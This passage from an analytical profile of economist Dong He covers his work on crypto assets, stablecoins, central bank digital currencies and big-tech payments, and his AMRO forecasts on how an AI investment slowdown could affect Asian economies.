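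He also mentioned "stable" coins, some of which hold a fixed value against a national currency. These stablecoins need a separate argument. If Americans pay with a coin worth one dollar, the dollar is still the unit of account and the Federal Reserve loses little, but if people in Argentina use the same coin, they are dollarizing their economy.

Dong He recommended three responses:

- Central banks should keep their currencies stable enough that people want to go on using them as units of account. His second mention of AI comes here, as a way to improve economic forecasts.
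- Governments should regulate crypto assets, so that they do not gain an advantage from lighter rules.
- Central banks should make their own money attractive for digital payments, for example by issuing a CBDC.

A CBDC could limit the monopoly power of private payment networks and help people who have little access to banks. If it paid interest, it would pass the central bank's rate on to the public when demand for reserves fell. It would also protect the income that central banks earn from issuing money, which in many developing countries pays for their operations and helps keep them independent.

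The first recommendation is the soundest, but it helps least in the countries most at risk. According to the 2016 note, virtual currencies were likely to spread mainly where people distrust monetary policy. A central bank cannot regain trust just by resolving to do better, and issuing a digital version of its currency does not remove people's reasons for avoiding it.

### Big tech, competition and the banks

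By 2020, large technology companies ran the most successful new payment systems, which used ordinary money. Dong He gave his personal views on these systems in a Yicai Global interview, *Central Bank Digital Currencies Help To Facilitate Fair Competition in Digital Age* (2020).

He started with *economies of scale*, which arise when serving more customers lowers the cost of serving each one. Banks have this advantage with large companies, while technology companies can use their data to lend cheaply to small firms. *Economies of scope* arise when selling several products together is cheaper than selling them separately. For example, a bank that knows a customer's finances can also sell that customer insurance. Dong He thought banks were more likely to lose this second advantage, because a shopping or social media platform may know the customer better than the bank does, which could leave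 banks operating as apps on another company's platform.

He did not expect technology companies to replace banks altogether. When a bank makes a loan, it creates a deposit and promises to exchange it for central bank money at par. A technology company cannot credibly make that promise unless it becomes a bank, as affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent had done. Banks also have an advantage in business payments, which are often large and irregular and may require a credit line.

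Payment platforms such as WeChat Pay are *two-sided markets*. They have to attract both shoppers and shops, and each group wants the platform if the other uses it. Platforms often charge one side nothing and earn their money from the other. Dong He, following the economist Jean Tirole, wanted regulators to look at both sides together and to ask whether a new competitor could still enter. If a platform spends 0.10 yuan on each side of a purchase, and charges the shopper nothing and the shop 0.60, a regulator who looked only at shoppers would see a company selling below cost to destroy its rivals, while one who looked only at shops would see a monopolist charging six times its cost.

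More competition can also make finance less stable. Dong He agreed with the Spanish economist Xavier Vives that stability is probably highest at an intermediate level of competition. Beyond that level, stability falls partly because competition shrinks banks' profits, leaving them with less to lose. For example, a bank might face a gamble with an even chance of earning it 20 million or ruining it. If its future profits are worth 100 million, it stands to gain 10 million on average and lose 50 million, so it refuses. If competition has cut those future profits to 10 million, the average loss is only 5 million, and the bank comes out ahead on average by accepting.

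Dong He therefore wanted tougher capital requirements to accompany easier entry. He thought competition in China was still well below the ideal level, so he welcomed big tech's arrival if it promoted healthy competition. He may have been right, but the ideal level is a poor guide to policy as long as nobody can locate it, and he offered no measurement of it.

His rule for regulating the newcomers was "same functions, same risks, same regulation", starting with a licence for every financial service. He admitted that "same risks" is hard to judge, because a technology company may be better than a bank at spotting bad borrowers but more exposed to data leaks and cyberattacks. He also warned that lending platforms could endanger the whole financial system if the money flowing through them grew large and unstable. Eight months later, Chinese authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant,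 the company behind Alipay. Draft rules published that week would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank.

In the same interview, Dong He doubted that Libra, Facebook's planned currency, could spread far beyond private networks if it had its own unit of account. For that, he said, banks would have to lend in it, and it would have no central bank to support it in a crisis. The project ended in early 2022 after long resistance from regulators, so his argument was never tested.

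### Would digital cash drain the banks?

If a CBDC lets people hold completely safe digital money at the central bank, they may withdraw the commercial bank deposits that fund loans. This danger is greater in a panic, because people can move money quickly by phone instead of queuing at a branch.

Dong He thought good design could deal with both problems. A CBDC that imitates cash and pays no interest competes much less with bank deposits. If the central bank pays interest, it can use *tiering*, paying an attractive rate on holdings up to a ceiling and a lower rate on anything above it. Ulrich Bindseil of the European Central Bank (ECB) had set out a detailed version of this idea that January.

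A saver with 50,000 yuan in a bank at 1.5 percent interest would gain 250 yuan a year by moving it all to a CBDC that paid 2 percent without tiers. With tiers that paid 2 percent on the first 3,000 yuan and nothing on the rest, moving 3,000 yuan would gain the saver 15 yuan a year, but moving the other 47,000 would lose 705. The bank would keep most of the deposit, and the saver would still have enough CBDC for everyday payments.

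Tiering is much less effective in a panic. Keeping the 47,000 yuan in the CBDC for a week costs the saver only about 14 yuan in lost interest. If the deposit is uninsured and the saver sees a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of it, the expected loss from leaving it in the bank is 47 yuan, so it makes sense to move the money. The ECB plans to limit how many digital euros each person can hold, which is a stronger protection because savers can't exceed the limit however much they fear a bank failure. In China, by contrast, banks have paid interest on balances in verified digital yuan wallets since 1 January 2026, and deposit insurance covers those balances, which makes the digital yuan more like an ordinary bank deposit.

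### Later work, and how the expectations have fared

Dong He also continued to work on financial stability, writing *A Monitoring Framework for Global Financial Stability* (2019) with Natalucci, his director Tobias Adrian and the economist Nellie Liang. They reasoned that shocks are hard to predict, but that authorities can watch for weaknesses, such as heavy debt, that make a shock worse. One of their main tools was growth-at-risk, an estimate of how low growth could be in a bad year. Adrian (2017) had presented it in *Assessing Global Financial Stability* as a way to link financial risks to economic performance. A credit boom can increase the risk of very low growth without changing the ordinary forecast. For example, forecasters may expect growth of 3 percent both before and after the boom, while the growth rate they give a one-in-twenty chance of falling below drops from –1 to –4 percent.

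In *Trust Bridges and Money Flows* (2023), Adrian, Garratt, Dong He and Mancini-Griffoli returned to the problem of slow and expensive payments between countries. They traced much of it to the need for trust. People have to trust the issuers of the money they accept, and issuers have to trust that users are not laundering it. Correspondent banks build this trust in pairs, at a high fixed cost. Ten banks dealing directly with one another need 45 such links, whereas a shared digital marketplace would need only ten, one for each bank. This comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of setting up a marketplace, since governments would still have to agree on who runs it and whose rules apply. In November 2025 the BIS still described cross-border payments as much more costly and less efficient than domestic ones.

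His articles on crypto assets became more urgent after 2016, when he treated financial stability as a concern for later. In December 2021, Adrian, Dong He and Narain argued in *Global Crypto Regulation Should be Comprehensive, Consistent, and Coordinated* that crypto assets were profoundly changing the monetary system. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on an algorithm to hold its value at one dollar, and the exchange FTX both collapsed in 2022. In July 2023, Dong He and three colleagues called for comprehensive policies to protect economies as well as investors.

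He was enthusiastic but patient about CBDC. In slides for a seminar in Singapore, *Central Bank Digital Currency* (2023), he called CBDC the monetary foundation of the digital economy. Earlier that year, in *Central Bank Digital Currency (CBDC)* (2023), he quoted Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

The short-run half of Amara's law has held up well, but the long-run half is still only a hope. Nigeria launched a CBDC in 2021, and Jookyung Ree found in a 2023 IMF paper that 98.5 percent of its wallets went unused in a typical week. In January 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop work on a CBDC. The ECB is continuing, but when it moved to the next stage of its project in October 2025, it gave 2029 as the earliest date for a digital euro. Central banks have been cautious about when to launch, as Dong He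 expected in the 2020 interview.

Crypto assets grew much faster, and their total value passed $4 trillion in 2025, more than 500 times the figure in the 2016 note. Hardly anyone sets wages or prices in them, so Dong He's doubts about private units of account have held up so far. The coins people use for payments are mostly stablecoins tied to the dollar, and in July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act to license and regulate their issuers. This makes his comparison with dollarization more relevant to countries with weak currencies than it was in 2018.

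The best evidence on payments comes from *DeFiying gravity* (Auer, Lewrick and Paulick, 2025), which studied the movement of Bitcoin, Ether and stablecoins across borders. Flows of stablecoins and small Bitcoin payments were strongly associated with high costs for ordinary remittances, consistent with the 2017 note. Capital controls appeared ineffective against these flows, a problem Dong He and his co-authors had pointed out in 2016, when the whole cryptocurrency market was worth $7 billion.

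## Chief economist at AMRO since June 2025

The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, which left South Korea with the bad loans that Dong He studied, also led the region's governments to set up their own emergency lending arrangement, the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation. It offers about $240 billion in currency swaps, according to Asia Trading Guide. A member that runs short of US dollars can swap its own currency for the other members' dollars and reverse the exchange later. AMRO has existed since 2011 to support the arrangement.

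In a crisis, lenders have to judge quickly whether a borrower is short of cash for a few months or has debts it can never repay. AMRO's economists monitor every member in ordinary times, so an assessment already exists when a member requests funds. That assessment matters most for the money a member can draw without an IMF programme (40 percent of its allotment, under a 2021 amendment), because the lenders cannot then rely on the IMF's judgement. Dong He wrote about a similar problem with banks in his 2000 paper on emergency loans.

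AMRO's highest body is an Executive Committee of finance ministry and central bank deputies from its 14 members. The committee reviews AMRO's annual report, most recently the *ASEAN+3 Regional Economic Outlook 2026* (2026), and approves its publication. The governments whose policies AMRO assesses therefore also approve the publication of its main assessment of them, although they need not share its conclusions. Quarterly updates have a shorter approval process. Six staff economists wrote the July 2026 update, *Quarterly Update of the ASEAN+3 Regional Economic Outlook* (Andhare, Ang and colleagues, 2026), and Dong He approved it. He shares responsibility for its forecasts, but they are the office's work.

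AMRO (2025) announced his appointment on 17 April 2025, after an international recruitment in which six committee members and AMRO's director sat on the interview panel. He started on 9 June, two weeks after his predecessor, Hoe Ee Khor, finished his term. Khor had also joined from the IMF, where he was a deputy director in the Asia and Pacific Department, as AMRO noted when it appointed him in 2016. Dong He directs the monitoring of individual economies and the region, and the related research.

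In his first weeks, the main worry was how badly new American tariffs would hurt the region. Dong He said that the region entered the turbulence "from a position of relative strength and resilience" and that most governments had acted early to soften the blow, according to The Star's *Asian regional economies shows strength in uncertain global climate, say economist* (2025). AMRO still cut its 2025 growth forecast to 3.8 percent. In October, AMRO (2025) raised it to 4.1 percent, and its current figure is 4.3 percent. He was right that the region was resilient, but AMRO attributed the October revision to a strong first half and better exports than expected, so the higher growth is weak evidence that early government action was the cause.

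### Three kinds of uncertainty

Since joining AMRO, Dong He has set out his own views most fully on interest rates, in an article for the trade journal Central Banking and a public lecture at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, both titled *Monetary Policy in Asia since the Pandemic*.

In the lecture, he said inflation peaked above 9 percent in the United States and near 11 percent in the euro area, but at only 3.6 percent in ASEAN+3. He attributed the region's lower peak to two decades of reform and a mix of policy tools. Its central banks raised interest rates less than those in the United States and Europe and used foreign reserves to steady their currencies, while governments helped households with energy and food costs.

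Inflation varied more across the region than the 3.6 percent average suggests. AMRO weights its regional averages by the size of each economy, so China, where inflation hardly rose, has the largest weight. Inflation reached almost 8 percent in Thailand in August 2022 and 8.7 percent in the Philippines in January 2023.

Dong He distinguished three kinds of uncertainty that central banks face:

- *Structural uncertainty* concerns how the economy works, for example how strongly a rise in interest rates reduces spending. Central banks can reduce it in advance through research.
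- *Radical uncertainty* concerns futures that nobody can list or assign probabilities to, such as the course of the COVID-19 pandemic in early 2020. It calls for contingency plans.
- *Disturbance uncertainty* concerns a shock that has just hit: what caused it, how large it is and whether it will last. Central banks have to deal with it in real time.

Most of his advice is about disturbance uncertainty. When prices jump, a central bank can raise interest rates at once or wait a few months for better data. Suppose an unnecessary rise reduces output by 2 units, and delaying a necessary one reduces it by an extra 2. Waiting is then better if the chance that the shock will last is below one half. If the delay instead reduces output by an extra 6 units, because people start to expect high inflation and demand higher wages, waiting is better only if that chance is below one quarter.

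Dong He called the benefit of better information the "option value of waiting". He thought many central banks fell behind in 2021–23 because they underestimated how long inflation would last. Such mistakes also undermine the economist William Brainard's classic argument that policymakers who are unsure of a policy's effects should use it sparingly. Dong He favoured moving gradually by default but acting fast when a shock looks persistent, and telling the public in advance how policy would respond in different circumstances.

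He shares this framework with his office. AMRO (2026) used the same three categories in its annual outlook, and the AMRO working paper *Monetary Policy under High Uncertainty* (2026) formally models the decision to wait.

The energy shock that followed the outbreak of conflict in the Middle East in late February 2026 was an early test. By July, the central banks of Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines had raised interest rates, while those of China, Malaysia and Thailand had not. Andhare and colleagues expected inflation in 2026 to average 5.7 percent in the Philippines but only 1.4 percent in Thailand, so it made sense for the two to respond differently. This fits Dong He's view that the same shock calls for different treatment in different countries, but almost any set of decisions would. The framework also gives little help in estimating how likely a shock is to last, which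 he acknowledged in the lecture is the core difficulty.

### The dollar in Asia

American interest rates still affect Asia partly because the US dollar is important in the region's trade and finance. In September 2025, Dong He said that the dollar remained the "premier" currency for trade in Asia and that Asian central banks were not trying to disrupt its role, according to Central Banking's *Credible Fed key to dollar's role in Asia*. He thought their preference for the dollar would depend on the United States keeping its institutions and financial system stable.

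AMRO economists were more worried in a July 2026 commentary. They argued that the commercial decisions of AI companies, cloud providers and payment networks were creating a "self-reinforcing dollar loop". For example, a Vietnamese firm might pay for computing power in dollars and use an AI agent that buys supplies through a dollar payment network. The firm would then have more reason to hold dollars and charge its own customers in them. Xinhua's *ASEAN+3 needs deeper AI, energy, payment integration to reduce dollar dependence* (2026) attributes the commentary to AMRO's economists and does not mention Dong He.

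The economists recommended more data centres in the region, powered by affordable and increasingly clean energy, and local-currency digital payment systems that AI agents can use. The worry is similar to Dong He's 2018 argument about currencies losing their role as units of account. The payment systems address it more directly than the data centres do, because a data centre in Malaysia may still charge in dollars.

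### Forecasts that depend on AI

By 2026, AMRO's forecasts depended heavily on demand for chips and equipment for AI data centres. The region's exports were almost 20 percent higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, and AI-related goods accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The table combines the June and July forecasts from Andhare and colleagues with the October forecasts from Morningstar's *Asia's Growth Vulnerable to AI-Related Demand, Amro Says* (2026).

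| Forecast for ASEAN+3, percent | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2026 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Growth in 2027 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Inflation in 2026 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Inflation in 2027 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The July update also includes a scenario in which the boom weakens. In the main forecast, global technology investment keeps growing strongly. In the scenario, it grows at first only at about its 2024 pace, and AI-related demand then weakens further. Growth in ASEAN+3 falls to 3.7 percent in 2026 and 2.5 percent in 2027, which would be the slowest since the Asian financial crisis apart from the pandemic years. The region's output would grow by about 6.3 percent from 2025 to 2027, compared with about 8.3 percent in the main forecast, leaving it roughly 1.8 percent lower in 2027.

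A slowdown could do this much damage partly because the boom has raised prices more than volumes. World semiconductor sales nearly doubled in the first five months of 2026, mainly because memory chips became more expensive. A factory that sells 100 chips at $20 instead of $10 doubles its revenue without making more chips, but it can lose that revenue just as quickly and then have less to invest. A crash in AI-related shares would add to the damage.

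In a more favourable scenario, technology investment is 5 percent higher than in the main forecast, and growth in 2027 reaches 4.7 percent. At a press conference on 5 October, Dong He called AI demand a two-sided risk. The downside to 2027 growth is 1.5 percentage points, about twice the upside of 0.7, but AMRO chose the size of both shocks, so the difference does not show that the region has more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news.

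Asked whether the AI boom was hiding weakness elsewhere, Dong He said there was "genuine momentum, but it is uneven", according to Morningstar. He said AI had offset part of the drag from high energy prices but had not sped up growth everywhere. The July revisions support this view. Andhare and colleagues raised their 2026 growth forecasts from 3.4 to 4.8 percent for Singapore and from 2.4 to 3.1 percent for South Korea, both large exporters of electronics. They left their forecasts unchanged for China at 4.5 percent, Indonesia at 5.0 percent and Japan at 0.6 percent.

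In April he called the view of the region as the world's factory "increasingly outdated", since it now accounts for 28 percent of the world's final demand, according to AMRO's *ASEAN+3 Confronts Severe Energy Shock from a Position of Strength*. An estimate in his lecture supports this. A 10 percent fall in Chinese demand would now reduce growth in the rest of the region by about 0.5 percent, five times as much as in 2000 and about as much as an equal fall in American demand. But the boom complicates his point, because much of the region's recent export growth depends on how much technology companies spend on data centres.

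### How a fall in AI shares could reach Asia

In July, AMRO rated weak technology demand a medium-probability, high-impact risk, as Gao (高, 2026) reported in *AMRO最新展望* for the Chinese outlet Yicai. It considered high energy prices and financial turbulence more likely. By October, AMRO estimated that an AI slowdown could cut 2027 growth by up to 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points for prolonged shipping disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, according to *อนาคตเอเชียแขวนบนเส้นด้าย แรงกระแทกหนักสุดหากกระแส AI ชะลอตัว* (2026) in the Thai outlet PostToday.

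AMRO's 2026 financial stability report, published on 5 October, describes how the damage from an AI market correction would spread. RYT9's Thai-language summary, *AMRO เตือนเอเชียเสี่ยงถูกกระทบหนักสุดหาก AI เกิดการปรับฐาน* (2026), lists five channels: lower technology exports, investment losses, money leaving the region, trouble refinancing for indebted technology and infrastructure companies, and weaker investor confidence.

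The export channel is large because ASEAN+3 accounts for two-thirds of the growth in the world's AI-related trade, including memory chips made in South Korea and semiconductors assembled in Malaysia. Debt could make the fall in orders worse, because the biggest cloud companies increasingly borrow to build data centres and may have to cut spending sharply if the returns disappoint.

Shocks can spread faster through share prices than through trade. AI companies make up much of South Korea's stock market, and shares in Japan and Hong Kong tend to move with American technology shares. A fall in share prices in New York can therefore hit all three markets even if nothing has gone wrong in their own economies.

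AMRO also warned of *forced deleveraging*, in which investors have to sell assets to reduce their debts. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million, half of them bought with borrowed money, and its lender insists that the debt never exceed half the value of the shares. If prices fall by 20 percent, the shares are worth $80 million but the debt is still $50 million. The fund has to sell $20 million of shares to cut its debt to $30 million, which is half the value of the $60 million of shares it has left. If many funds do this at once, prices fall again, and lenders become more cautious with everyone.

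These links are in some tension with another of the report's findings. Central banks in ASEAN+3 may be able to focus more on domestic conditions, according to *Divergence from global cycles gives Asia policy room* (Thomson, 2026). Both findings could be right if credit in the region has become less tied to global conditions while share prices have become more tied to them. But a central bank would still have to respond if a crash abroad made domestic banks cut lending.

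Dong He said on 5 October that some warning signs had appeared but that the situation was not yet alarming, according to PostToday. AMRO's staff judge how likely a correction is by tracking AI companies' valuations, debts, funding sources and the actual demand for their products.

Actual demand is probably the most important of these indicators for growth in the region. The 2.5 percent growth in the July scenario depends on companies slowing their investment in technology, and share prices can fall for months before that happens, or without it happening.
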